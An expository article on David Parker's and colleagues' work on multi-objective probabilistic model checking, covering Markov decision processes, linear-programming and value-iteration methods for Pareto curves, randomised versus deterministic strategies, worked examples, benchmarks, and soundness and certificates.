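# David Parker's work on multi-objective probabilistic model checking and strategy synthesis

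## What it means to check several objectives at once

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for analysing systems whose behaviour is partly random, such as a network that loses messages or a robot that sometimes misses its destination. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and states a requirement in a formal language. One example, from the manual of the widely used tool PRISM, is that the probability of a failure within 10 time units is below 0.01. The tool then computes whether the model meets the requirement. In the multi-objective version, the engineer has several requirements for the same system, such as a high probability of delivering a message and a low expected use of energy. Improving one often worsens another, so the engineer wants to know which combinations are possible and how the system should act to achieve a chosen one.

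David Parker, a professor of computer science at Oxford, has worked on this problem with several co-authors since about 2010. He leads the development of PRISM, which he first created as part of his doctoral thesis. According to a conference talk, PRISM (2024), development began in Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release was in 2001. PRISM is free and open source, and its current version, 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026.

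The line of work starts with a paper that Parker did not write, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* by Etessami, Kwiatkowska, Vardi and Yannakakis (2008, first presented in 2007). They showed how to decide, in time polynomial in the size of the model, whether one controller can satisfy several temporal logic properties, each with its own required probability. They did not treat costs or rewards, such as energy and time, and they did not implement the method. Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu (2011) added expected rewards and an implementation in PRISM in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. Others had already studied several rewards at once with discounting, under which a reward counts for less the later it comes, but Forejt and colleagues point out that discounting does not accurately capture a quantity like the expected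 total time for an algorithm to finish. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) then added deadlines, the trade-off curve itself and a faster algorithm in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*. Parker notes in *Publications* that most of his papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order does not show who contributed what.

### Models and strategies

The standard model in this work is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of available actions in each state. When the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with probability $\delta(s,a)(s')$. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability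 0.4.

The model specifies the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and a strategy chooses which action to take. Formally, a strategy is a function from the history so far (the states visited and the actions taken) to a probability distribution over the actions now available. Many papers call it a "policy" or "adversary". A deterministic strategy gives probability 1 to a single action, while a randomised strategy may choose by chance. A strategy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state.

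Fix a strategy $\sigma$, and only chance remains, so every event has a definite probability. One kind of objective is a probability of this sort, for instance the probability of ever reaching a target state. The other kind is an expected total reward. The modeller attaches a number $\rho(s,a)$ to each action in each state (minutes, joules, messages sent), adds the numbers up along a run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$, and averages over all the runs that $\sigma$ can produce:

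$$\mathrm{ExpTot}^{\sigma}(\rho)=\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\rho(s_i,a_i)\Big]$$

A cost is a reward that one wants to keep small. Rewards can be summed over $k$ steps or over an infinite run, and for infinite runs the papers impose conditions that keep the relevant totals finite. A probability objective can also be written as a reward objective. If the system collects a one-off reward of 1 when it first reaches a target, its expected total reward equals its probability of reaching that target. The 2012 paper converts every probability into a reward this way before computing anything.

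Events can also be more complex than reaching a target. Linear temporal logic expresses properties of a whole run, using operators such as F ("eventually") and G ("always"). For example, G F "good" means that the run visits good states infinitely often. Etessami and colleagues give the example of a server with two clients, where the property for each client is that every request eventually gets a response. Raising the probability of this for one client may require lowering it for the other.

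### Every strategy or some strategy

The same formula can be used for verification or synthesis. In *Multi-objective Reasoning with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2019) gives the example `P<=0.1 [ F "err" ]`, which limits the probability of ever reaching an error state to 0.1. Verification checks whether the formula holds under every strategy, while synthesis looks for one strategy under which it holds. Verification suits a model whose choices are outside the engineer's control, such as those made by an unknown scheduler or an attacker, and synthesis suits a model of a controller that the engineer is free to design. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe a clear shift towards synthesis in recent years, most of all in robotics.

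For one objective, the difference between asking whether every strategy satisfies it and asking whether some strategy does is only the difference between a worst case and a best case. It matters more when there are two. An engineer can verify that properties A and B both hold under every strategy by checking each property separately. Separate checks are not enough to show that some strategy satisfies both, because one strategy may satisfy A and another may satisfy B, and the system can follow only one of them.

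A three-action example from Etessami and colleagues shows that objectives achievable separately may not be achievable together. The first action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. A controller can therefore achieve 0.6 for target 1 or 0.8 for target 2. But to reach target 1 with probability 0.6, it has to take the first action every time, so it never reaches target 2.

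The same difficulty arises in verification when the property is conditional. Engineers who check a large system piece by piece want results of the form "if this component fails with probability at most 0.02, the whole system's error probability stays below some limit". Forejt and colleagues look for a counterexample, a single strategy that satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee, because checking the two separately doesn't help. If no such strategy exists, the result holds. This search also means determining whether one strategy can meet several conditions at once.

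### The three queries

The 2012 paper distinguishes three queries, each of which can be written in PRISM with the keyword `multi`. According to PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, a formula inside `multi(...)` concerns, by default, whether some strategy satisfies it, while the same formula on its own concerns all strategies. In a 2019 talk, Parker illustrated the queries with a battery-powered device that has a message to send.

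An achievability query has a yes-or-no answer. The user sets a bound for every objective, and the answer is yes if a single strategy meets them all:

`multi(P>=0.95 [ F "send" ], R{"time"}>=10 [ C ])`

Here `R{"time"}` with `C` is the expected total of a reward named "time", which measures hours of battery life. The query is true if some strategy both sends the message with probability at least 0.95 and gives an expected battery life of at least 10 hours.

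A numerical query drops the bound on one objective and optimises it, subject to the bounds on the others:

`multi(Pmax=? [ F "send" ], R{"time"}>=10 [ C ])`

The answer is the highest probability of sending the message among strategies with an expected battery life of at least 10 hours. If no strategy meets that bound, the query has no answer.

A Pareto query has no bounds at all:

`multi(Pmax=? [ F "send" ], R{"time"}max=? [ C ])`

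A Pareto query returns the Pareto curve, a set of points that each give one value per objective. A point is achievable if one strategy can meet all its values together. One achievable point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The curve consists of the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates, so improving one objective from any point on the curve means giving up some of another. With the curve, one can answer any achievability or numerical query about the same objectives without running the model checker again.

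The objectives can be two rewards as well as two probabilities. In 2011 Forejt and colleagues used a machine that can run each of two jobs fast or slow. A fast run takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy and fails with probability 0.1. A slow run takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and never fails. If the machine must finish with probability 1 and use at most 20 units of energy in expectation, the verification query is false, because even one fast run pushes the energy over the limit and so not every strategy complies. The numerical query for the least expected time returns 6, because the machine must run both jobs slowly to stay within the limits.

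### Two targets and two actions

The running example in Forejt and colleagues' 2012 paper is small enough to solve by hand. It has two targets, and the controller chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ in the initial state. Choosing $a$ leads to the first target with probability 0.4 and to the second with probability 0.6, written (0.4, 0.6). Choosing $b$ gives (0.1, 0.9).

Is (0.2, 0.7) achievable? Action $a$ falls short on the second target and action $b$ falls short on the first. But a controller that tosses a fair coin between them gets (0.25, 0.75), which is enough on both counts. More generally, a controller that picks $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise gets

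$$(0.1+0.3p,\;\; 0.9-0.3p)$$

and any $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3 will do.

The point (0.4, 0.7) cannot be achieved, because the first value requires $p=1$ and the second requires $p$ to be at most 2/3. A quicker argument is that the two probabilities add up to 1 for every $p$, while 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.1.

For the numerical query, suppose the goal is to maximize the probability of the first target while keeping that of the second at least 0.7. The controller should raise $p$ until the second probability drops to 0.7, at $p=2/3$. The first probability is then 0.3, which is the answer to the query.

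With the first probability on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the Pareto curve is the straight segment from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.6). Every point below or to the left of the segment is also achievable, since the values are lower bounds and a strategy may exceed them. The achievable set is therefore a rectangle, 0.4 wide and 0.9 high, with its top right corner cut off. The missing corner, (0.4, 0.9), combines the best values for each target alone.

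This set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The same is true for every MDP and every set of objectives of the kinds above, given finite rewards, because a coin toss can combine any two strategies, with values $x$ and $y$, into a third. The combined strategy tosses a coin once at the start that comes up heads with probability $p$, then follows the first strategy on heads and the second on tails. Probabilities and expected totals are averages over runs, so the combined strategy has values $px+(1-p)y$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, these values cover the whole line between the two points.

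The achievable set is still convex when infinitely many deterministic strategies matter. A second problem from Forejt and colleagues, on the same MDP, is an example. Its objectives are to reach the first target within two steps and to earn a high expected reward. Each deterministic strategy that matters has its own point on the graph, and the Pareto curve runs along the top edge of the convex region.

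Convexity also means that as the controller moves along the Pareto curve, each further unit of probability it gives up for one target gains no more for the other than the unit before it. With the three actions of Etessami and colleagues, the curve runs from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 0.8). On the first stretch, giving up 0.1 of the probability for target 1 gains 0.5 for target 2. On the second, giving up the remaining 0.5 gains only 0.3.

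## Linear programming and the need for randomised strategies

When a model has only one decision, one can find the achievable points by hand. But a realistic model may have thousands of states, and a strategy may act differently after every history, so there are infinitely many strategies to consider. The method that Forejt and colleagues published in 2011 instead solves for the expected number of times the system takes each action in each state. These expected counts satisfy linear equations, and every objective is a linear function of them. Finding the best counts is therefore a linear program, which means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and fast solvers exist for this.

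### Preparing the model

A temporal property such as "every request eventually gets a response" depends on the whole run, while the equations involve only the current state. The method therefore builds a deterministic Rabin automaton for each property, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and records what matters for that property. For "the job eventually finishes", the automaton needs just two states, "not yet" and "finished". The method then forms the product of the model and the automata, in which each state combines a model state with a state of every automaton. Whether a run of the product satisfies a property depends only on which states it visits infinitely often.

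The next difficulty is that, without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, as Etessami and colleagues point out. Rewards make this worse, as Forejt and colleagues show with a three-state model. From the initial state $s_0$, the system can move to $s_1$ or $s_2$, where it stays forever. In $s_1$ it repeats an action $a$ that earns a reward of 1 each time, while in $s_2$ it repeats an action $b$ that earns nothing.

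Suppose the system must avoid $a$ forever with probability at least 0.999999 and earn an expected reward of at least a million. A strategy can move to $s_1$ with probability 0.000001 and to $s_2$ otherwise. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so this strategy would meet any finite reward target. Forejt and colleagues call such behaviour unnatural and warn that it could mask errors in a model's design.

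They therefore assume that every reward the user wants to maximise or bound from below has a finite upper limit across the strategies that meet the probability objectives. In the three-state model, this assumption fails for any required probability below 1. If the required probability is exactly 1, the system can never enter $s_1$, so the highest possible reward is 0 and the assumption holds.

To check the assumption, the method looks for end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a controller can keep the system forever while still being able to reach any state in the set from any other. The assumption fails exactly when some strategy meets the probability objectives and also has a positive chance of reaching a rewarded action inside an end component. This condition involves only probabilities, so the earlier multi-objective algorithm of Etessami and colleagues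 can check it.

If the assumption holds, no acceptable strategy takes such an action, so the method deletes them all. If this leaves a state without any actions, the method deletes that state and every action that might lead to it, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the three-state model with a required probability of 1, the method deletes action $a$ first, then $s_1$, then the move from $s_0$ to $s_1$.

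The remaining step is to turn probabilities into rewards. For reaching a target, a one-off reward of 1 is enough, but an infinite run may satisfy a property without doing so at any single moment. The method therefore finds end components in which the system can stay forever, collect no further reward and satisfy some set of the properties with probability 1. It adds an exit action from the states of each such component to a new final state. Taking this action represents a decision to stay in the component forever and earns a reward of 1 for each property in the set. The expected total reward for each property is then the probability of satisfying it.

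### The linear program

Let $y_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The system must leave each state as often as it arrives there:

$$\sum_{a} y_{s,a} \;=\; \mathrm{init}(s)+\sum_{s',a'}\delta(s',a')(s)\;y_{s',a'}$$

Here $\mathrm{init}(s)$ is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. The left side counts departures from $s$, and the right side counts arrivals, including the start of the run. Every state except the final one has such an equation. The counts of the exit actions must also add up to 1, so that the system exits with probability 1, and no count may be negative.

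An objective that requires an expected reward of at least $r_j$ becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_j(s,a)\;y_{s,a}\;\ge\; r_j$$

with $\le$ in place of $\ge$ for a limit on a cost. The probability objectives now have the same form. For a numerical query, the quantity to optimise is another sum of this kind. For an achievability query, any solution of the constraints will do.

A solution also yields a strategy:

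$$\sigma(s)(a)=\frac{y_{s,a}}{\sum_{a'}y_{s,a'}}$$

In each state, the strategy takes each action with a probability proportional to its count. If two actions in the same state have positive counts, the strategy randomises between them.

This strategy is memoryless on the prepared model, and Forejt and colleagues prove that no strategy with memory can do better there. On the original model it needs memory, sometimes a lot, because the controller has to track the automata's states itself. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a system that first moves left or right at random $k$ times, after which the controller chooses left or right $k$ times. To visit all $2k$ targets with probability 1, the controller must choose the opposite of each earlier outcome. Remembering all these outcomes takes $2^k$ memory states, or 1,024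 for 20 targets.

The running time of the 2011 method grows polynomially with the size of the model but doubly exponentially with the length of the temporal formulas. The bound is the same for a single formula, and in typical applications the formulas are far smaller than the model, so the doubly exponential growth is less of a limitation.

### Two jobs and a limit on energy

The two-job machine from the previous section illustrates the linear program. A fast run (time 1, energy 20) fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine must repeat the job, while a slow run (time 3, energy 10) never fails. Forejt and colleagues also loosen the limit on expected energy to 30 and look for the minimum expected time to finish both jobs.

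Write $y_{1F}$ and $y_{1S}$ for the expected numbers of fast and slow runs of the first job, and $y_{2F}$ and $y_{2S}$ for those of the second. The machine arrives at the first job once at the start and again after every failed fast run, so $y_{1F}+y_{1S}=1+0.1\,y_{1F}$. It arrives at the second job once the first is done, and again after every failure there. The flow constraints therefore simplify to

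$$0.9\,y_{1F}+y_{1S}=1,\qquad 0.9\,y_{2F}+y_{2S}=1$$

Let $F=y_{1F}+y_{2F}$ be the expected number of fast runs in total. The expected number of slow runs is then $2-0.9F$, which gives

$$\text{energy}=20F+10(2-0.9F)=20+11F,\qquad \text{time}=F+3(2-0.9F)=6-1.7F$$

Each fast run therefore uses 11 more units of energy and saves 1.7 units of time. With an energy limit of 30, $F$ can be at most $10/11$, so the least expected time is $6-17/11=49/11$, or about 4.45.

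Only the total $F$ matters, so there are many optimal solutions. The paper's solution uses fast runs only for the first job, with $y_{1F}=10/11$ and $y_{1S}=2/11$. The controller therefore runs the first job fast with probability $(10/11)/(12/11)=5/6$ and slow with probability $1/6$, choosing again after each failure, and runs the second job slowly.

A deterministic controller can't match this, even with unlimited memory. Slow runs never fail, so nothing random happens before the first fast run. A deterministic controller therefore either never makes a fast run or is certain to make at least one. If it makes one, $F$ is at least 1 and the expected energy is at least 31, which is over the limit. The only deterministic strategy within the limit is to run both jobs slowly, which takes 6 units of time.

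The controller could also make a single random choice before it starts. With probability 9/11 it runs the first job fast until it is done and the second slowly, and with probability 2/11 it runs both slowly. The following table compares these strategies. Its last column gives the probability that a single execution uses more than 30 units of energy, which happens exactly when the first fast attempt fails.

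| Strategy | Expected time | Expected energy | Probability of using more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs slow | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| First job fast until done, second slow | 37/9 ≈ 4.11 | 290/9 ≈ 32.2 | 0.1 |
| One toss between these two (2/11 and 9/11) | 49/11 ≈ 4.45 | 30 | 9/110 ≈ 0.082 |
| Strategy from the linear program | 49/11 ≈ 4.45 | 30 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

The single toss does as well as the linear program's strategy on both objectives. Main and Randour (2025) prove a much more general result in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*. They show that if expected payoffs are finite under every strategy, choosing randomly at the start among finitely many deterministic strategies can achieve any combination of expected payoffs that some strategy achieves.

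### Averages and individual runs

The single toss also shows a weakness of such guarantees. The limit of 30 holds on average before the toss, but with probability 9/11 the controller then follows a plan with an expected energy of 32.2, which breaks the limit. Bounding the average is appropriate if the limit is an electricity budget for thousands of runs. But if it is the capacity of a battery that has to last for one run, the linear program's strategy will drain the battery about one time in twelve. Forbidding the toss would not be enough to fix this, because a bound on an expected value doesn't limit single runs under a deterministic strategy either.

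One reply is to bound the runs directly. A percentile query, as defined by Randour and colleagues, sets a threshold for a quantity and a minimum probability that a run meets it. A traveller might want to arrive within a given time in 95% of cases and keep fuel consumption below some level in half of cases. The runs that satisfy one constraint need not satisfy the other. On the machine, running the first job fast until it is done and the second slowly keeps energy use within 30 in 90% of runs, although average energy use is over 30. A user therefore has to decide whether a limit applies to the average or to a given proportion of runs.

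To answer percentile queries about total costs, Randour and colleagues add the running totals to the state and stop counting once a total exceeds the largest threshold. This turns the problem into reaching several targets, each with its own required probability. The enlarged model grows with the thresholds and exponentially with the number of different costs. The costs must be non-negative, because no algorithm can solve the problem in general if both positive and negative costs can occur.

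Percentile queries can still require randomised strategies. Randour and colleagues give the example of a controller with two actions, each of which satisfies a different one of two constraints and always violates the other. If each constraint must hold with probability at least 1/2, the controller has to choose each action with probability 1/2. This strategy meets both probability requirements, although every run violates one of the constraints.

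A stricter approach is to require some properties to hold on every run. Sproston (2026), in *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives*, combines "sure" objectives, which every possible run under the strategy must satisfy, with "threshold" objectives, which need only a minimum probability. A coin toss can't weaken a sure objective, because every plan the coin might select must satisfy it. If the machine had to stay within 30 units of energy on every run, it would have to run both jobs slowly, since any fast run might fail, and this would add about 1.5 units of time.

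Sproston's results concern models with real-valued clocks and build on earlier algorithms for finite MDPs. Those algorithms can combine one sure objective with several thresholds for reaching states that the system never leaves, in time exponential in the input size. The objectives cover reaching states and long-run behaviour. Sproston leaves rewards to future work, so an energy limit would have to be encoded in the states, for instance as a running total. Some combinations of objectives also require a strategy with infinite memory, which no real controller has.

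### Doing without randomisation

Some users will not accept a randomised strategy at all. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) note that random choices make behaviour hard to reproduce and therefore hard to debug, that such choices are unpopular in medicine, and that manufacturers want all copies of a product to have the same design. Delgrange and colleagues therefore look for the best deterministic strategies with little or no memory.

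Deciding whether a deterministic memoryless strategy can achieve a given point is NP-complete, even with two objectives, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. The proof uses a simple model. The model first selects one of $n$ numbers at random, each with a probability proportional to its size, and the controller sends each number to target 1 or target 2. A controller that randomises can split the probability between the targets in any ratio, but without randomisation, achieving an exact ratio means finding a subset of the numbers with a prescribed sum, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

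In practice, Delgrange and colleagues can often reuse the linear program from 2011. They add a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, so that only one action per state can have a positive count. These variables make the program much harder to solve, but solving it is still far easier than trying every strategy, since their test models often have more than $10^{10{,}000}$ strategies.

They tested the approach on 13 benchmarks in the model checker Storm, with a two-hour time limit and a precision of 1% of each objective's range. Running time depended more on a model's structure than on its size. A model of an unmanned aircraft with about 200,000 states and two objectives took 400 seconds. A scheduling problem with only 117 states and three objectives took 2,042 seconds, and a mutual-exclusion protocol with 1,795 states and three objectives did not finish.

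Memory can partly replace randomisation in a strategy, because a strategy that counts steps can exploit the randomness already in the model. In one of their examples, a randomised strategy reaches two targets with probabilities $0.5^k$ and $1-0.5^k$ by taking one action with probability $0.5^k$. A deterministic strategy can achieve the same point by waiting $k$ steps before taking that action, but it needs $k$ memory states. The amount of memory needed therefore depends on the chosen point, and no fixed amount is enough for all points.

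### A disk drive and a consensus protocol

Forejt and colleagues applied the 2011 method to a power manager for an IBM TravelStar disk drive. PRISM could already evaluate an existing power management policy, but the new method constructed one that minimised expected power consumption under limits on quantities such as the expected length of the job queue, the expected number of lost jobs and the probability that a request waits longer than a given number of steps. They plotted the lowest expected power at which the modelled drive could meet different limits on queue length and lost jobs, showing how this minimum rises as the limits tighten.

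They also used the method for assume-guarantee verification, which checks large systems piece by piece. Once one component is known to satisfy an assumption, an achievability query searches for a counterexample in the other, and the property holds if the answer is "no". For the two-job machine, the assumption might be that a controller requests at most half a slow run on average, so $2-0.9F$ is at most 1/2. Then $F$ is at least 5/3, and the expected time, $6-1.7F$, is at most 19/6. The largest test was a randomised consensus protocol, in which several processes have to agree on a value. With three processes, four rounds and the protocol's parameter $K$ set to 20, the full model has 65.6 million states, and PRISM ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes. Checking by parts took 1,697 seconds and bounded the expected number of steps by 11,840. Such a bound is safe but can be loose. With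 $K=2$, where PRISM could also check the whole model, the true maximum was 212 steps and the bound was 260.3.

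## Computing the Pareto curve

An engineer tracing a trade-off curve with the linear program has to solve it again for each new set of limits, and it runs out of memory on large models. In 2012 Forejt and colleagues replaced it with a search that optimises one weighted sum of the objectives at a time.

### Using each answer twice

Suppose that every objective is an expected total reward to maximise, with costs counted as negative rewards and probabilities as one-off rewards. The algorithm picks non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that add up to 1. Because expectations add, the weighted sum of the expected totals is itself the expected total of a single reward, $\sum_i w_i\rho_i(s,a)$. Maximising it is an ordinary one-objective problem, and value iteration can solve it. This method keeps an estimate $x_s$ of the best score obtainable from each state, starts all the estimates at 0, and repeats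 the update

$$x_s \;\leftarrow\; \max_{a}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'}\Big)$$

until the estimates barely change. The maximising actions form a deterministic strategy. A second series of updates, with those actions fixed, gives the strategy's value on each objective separately. These values are the coordinates of a point $q$.

The point tells the algorithm two things. It is achievable, and so is any mixture of $q$ with points found earlier, along with everything worse than such a mixture. And since no strategy has a higher weighted score than $q$, nothing beyond the line through $q$ with that score is achievable. (With three objectives the line becomes a plane.)

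For an achievability query, the algorithm picks weights under which the user's target scores higher than every point in the region known to be achievable. Such weights exist whenever the target is outside the region, because the region is convex. If the best strategy under these weights scores less than the target, the target is not achievable. Otherwise the algorithm extends the region to include that strategy's values and repeats the process until the region contains the target.

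In the two-target example, action $a$ gives (0.4, 0.6), action $b$ gives (0.1, 0.9), and the user wants (0.2, 0.7). With weights (0.5, 0.5), both actions score 0.5 and the requested point scores 0.45, so the algorithm cannot rule it out. Suppose value iteration returns $a$. Its point falls short on the second target, so the algorithm next gives that target more weight, in the ratio 1 to 8. Action $b$ now scores higher, which adds the point (0.1, 0.9). The requested point lies below the segment between the two points found, so the answer is yes. If the user had wanted (0.4, 0.7), which scores 0.55 with equal weights, the answer would have been no after the first step.

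To build the final strategy, the algorithm looks for a way to mix the points it has found so that the result is at least as good as the target on every objective. Here any probability between 1/3 and 2/3 for $a$ works. The controller makes this random choice only once, at the start. With two objectives, a mixture of two deterministic strategies is always enough, even if the search considered more.

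A numerical query uses the same search but raises the target as it proceeds. To maximise the first probability while keeping the second at 0.7 or more, the algorithm starts from (0.1, 0.7), where 0.1 is the lowest possible value of the first. Once it has found both actions' points, the known region reaches (0.3, 0.7), which becomes the new target. The algorithm then uses weights of (0.5, 0.5) to check that no strategy has a higher weighted sum than this point, and returns 0.3.

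### Closing the gap

A Pareto query doesn't specify a target point, so the algorithm chooses one from the gap between the points shown to be achievable and those ruled out. For two objectives, it first optimises each one alone. In the two-target example, this gives both actions' points and two bounding lines, which meet at (0.4, 0.9), the best point not yet ruled out. The algorithm then picks the weights (0.5, 0.5), which separate this corner from the region known to be achievable, and finds that no strategy has a weighted sum above 0.5. The line for this new bound runs along the segment between the two known points, so the gap is closed after three optimisations.

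The three actions of Etessami and colleagues, with points (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), take five:

| Weights | Best point | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | No strategy exceeds 0.6 for target 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) | No strategy exceeds 0.8 for target 2 |
| (4/7, 3/7) | (0.5, 0.5) | The curve has a corner between the first two points |
| (5/6, 1/6) | (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) tie | The edge between them is final |
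| (3/8, 5/8) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8) tie | The edge between them is final |

Each optimisation therefore either finds a new part of the curve or confirms an edge. On a larger model, the algorithm can stop earlier, once the distance between the two regions is below a threshold set by the user.

### Deadlines

Value iteration also makes deadlines easy to handle because it already works backwards one step at a time, whereas a linear program would need a separate copy of the model for every step up to the deadline. The 2012 algorithm first runs the updates for the objectives without deadlines until they settle. It then performs one update for each step before the longest deadline, from the last step to the first, leaving out the rewards of any objective whose deadline has passed by that step. The resulting strategy may choose differently at each step until the last deadline has passed, after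 which it depends only on the current state.

Forejt and colleagues work through an example that gives weight 0.3 to the probability of reaching the first target within three steps and 0.7 to an expected reward with no deadline. The first phase yields a reward of 1.9, which contributes 1.33 to the weighted score. Three more updates add a probability of 0.1, which contributes 0.03 and brings the total to 1.36.

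Once converted to rewards, objectives without deadlines must be all non-negative or all non-positive, because value iteration is unsound for totals that mix the two. A user can therefore minimise expected time under a limit on energy, but cannot require a minimum total profit and a maximum total cost in the same query. The restriction does not rule out combining probability objectives, because a small change to the model reverses their direction. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that a later algorithm removes the restriction for models in which no strategy can keep the system running forever without reaching a final state.

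### Few steps in practice

Each optimisation reaches a new part of the curve's surface, so the search must end. But the number of corners and edges can grow exponentially with the size of the model, the deadlines and the number of objectives. Although each optimisation can in theory be solved in polynomial time, tools mostly use value iteration or policy iteration. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that these generally need exponential time in the worst case.

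The benchmarks stayed far below this. Numerical queries needed 2 to 8 points, two-objective curves needed 2 to 11, and three-objective curves needed about 60. Forejt and colleagues ran the tests on a 2.66 GHz PC with 8 GB of memory. They stopped value iteration when no estimate changed by more than $10^{-6}$, and stopped refining a curve when the gap was below $10^{-4}$. All times in the table are in seconds.

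| Model | States | Objectives | Numerical query, linear program | Numerical query, value iteration | Points on curve | Time for curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 processes | 61,017 | 2 | 144.06 | 0.87 | 3 | 1.06 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, one more round | 181,129 | 2 | out of memory | 2.83 | 3 | 3.44 |
| Zeroconf (network addresses) | 29,572 | 2 | 5.25 | 1.69 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Team formation | 907,993 | 3 | out of memory | 9.49 | 57 | 141.76 |
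| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | 2 | out of memory | 3,938.94 | 10 | 5,361.86 |
| Power manager, 100 steps | 636 | 2 | not supported | 4.50 | 6 | 0.12 |

The speedup ranged from a factor of about 3 on one Zeroconf model to about 165 on the smaller consensus model in the table. The comparison is with PRISM's own implementation of the 2011 method, so a better linear programming solver might have narrowed the gap. A single numerical query on the largest model still took over an hour, even though the search needed only 8 points, because the individual optimisations were slow. Adding a third objective instead increased the number of points. On the team-formation model, the curve went from 6 points to 57, and the time from 13 seconds to 142.

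The curves are also useful for checking a system piece by piece. For Zeroconf, Forejt and colleagues plotted the bound on the whole system's error probability against the assumed reliability of one component. An engineer who doesn't yet know how reliable the component will be can read off the bound for any level of reliability.

### How far to trust the numbers

The stopping test is the weak point, because a small change in the estimates does not imply a small error. Suppose that a controller keeps retrying an operation that succeeds with probability 0.00001 each time. The true probability of eventual success is 1. After $n$ updates the estimate is $1-0.99999^n$, and each update adds slightly less than the one before. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, value iteration stops when the estimate is about 0.9, so the error is about 0.1, or 100,000 times the threshold.

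In a multi-objective search, such an error can make either a "yes" or a "no" wrong. If the objectives are probabilities or rewards to maximise, the estimates rise towards the true values. The points found are then achievable, apart from rounding, because the strategy achieves at least the values reported. But the bounding lines may be too low and cut off other achievable points, so a "no" may be wrong. If the objectives are costs to minimise, value iteration may stop before it has added up all the cost. It then underestimates the cost of a point, so a "yes" may be wrong. Forejt and colleagues report that smaller thresholds gave very similar results on their benchmarks. This suggests that the errors were small on those models, but does not guarantee the same for others.

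For a single objective, interval iteration addresses this problem by also computing estimates that approach the true value from the other side and stopping when the two are close together. Parker co-wrote a 2017 paper on the method, but PRISM's manual lists it as unsupported for multi-objective queries. Even for a single objective, rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make both bounds wrong. For this reason, PRISM and two other tools, Storm and mcsta, have given a wrong answer on one small model, even when the user requested a sound method.

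In the master's thesis *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, van Wijk (2024) found several mistakes in leading model checkers, traced their origins and fixed most of them. Van Wijk then reimplemented the most common multi-objective algorithms from their papers and found mistakes in some of those papers. Some disagreements between tools concern semantics rather than arithmetic. D'Argenio and colleagues report that current tools return inconsistent results on models where the system can stay in an end component forever.

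Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk (2026) address the accuracy problem in *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking*. According to RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026*, they approximate the result from below and above, converging to a sound answer. The method keeps the two regions of the 2012 algorithm but requires that numerical error never push either across the true curve. It is practical on large models. D'Argenio and colleagues used the mcsta implementation of the method to compute reference curves, including one for a model with 28.3 million states in 52 minutes, on a modern desktop processor with 128 gigabytes of memory.

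A different answer is to make the result checkable, so that nobody has to trust the program that computed it. *Certificates and witnesses for multi-objective queries in Markov decision processes*, which first appeared in 2024, describes algorithms that return each result with a certificate that a separate program can easily validate. In the two-target example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and the number 0.5 for the initial state are enough to prove that (0.4, 0.7) is unachievable. The checker confirms that, under these weights, neither action scores more than 0.5 and (0.4, 0.7) scores 0.55. On a larger model with non-negative rewards, the certificate gives one non-negative number per state. The checker confirms that, for every action, the immediate weighted reward plus the expected number at the next state is at most the number at the current state. This takes a single pass through the model in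 exact arithmetic, and its validity doesn't depend on how value iteration arrived at the numbers or when it stopped.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-Regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to temporal properties of infinite runs. Proving such a property depends on correctly identifying the model's end components, so the certificates cover that step too.

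### Larger models and exact curves

Value iteration, whether sound or not, stores a number for every state. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid this by using simulation and representing each deterministic strategy as a 32-bit integer. When a simulated run reaches a state with several actions, a hash function combines the integer with the state to pick one. The same integer therefore always gives the same choice in a given state, and the memory needed does not grow with the number of states. They try thousands of random integers, estimate each strategy's values with confidence intervals, and join the pessimistic ends of the intervals into a region. With a chosen level of confidence, 90% in their experiments, the whole region is achievable.

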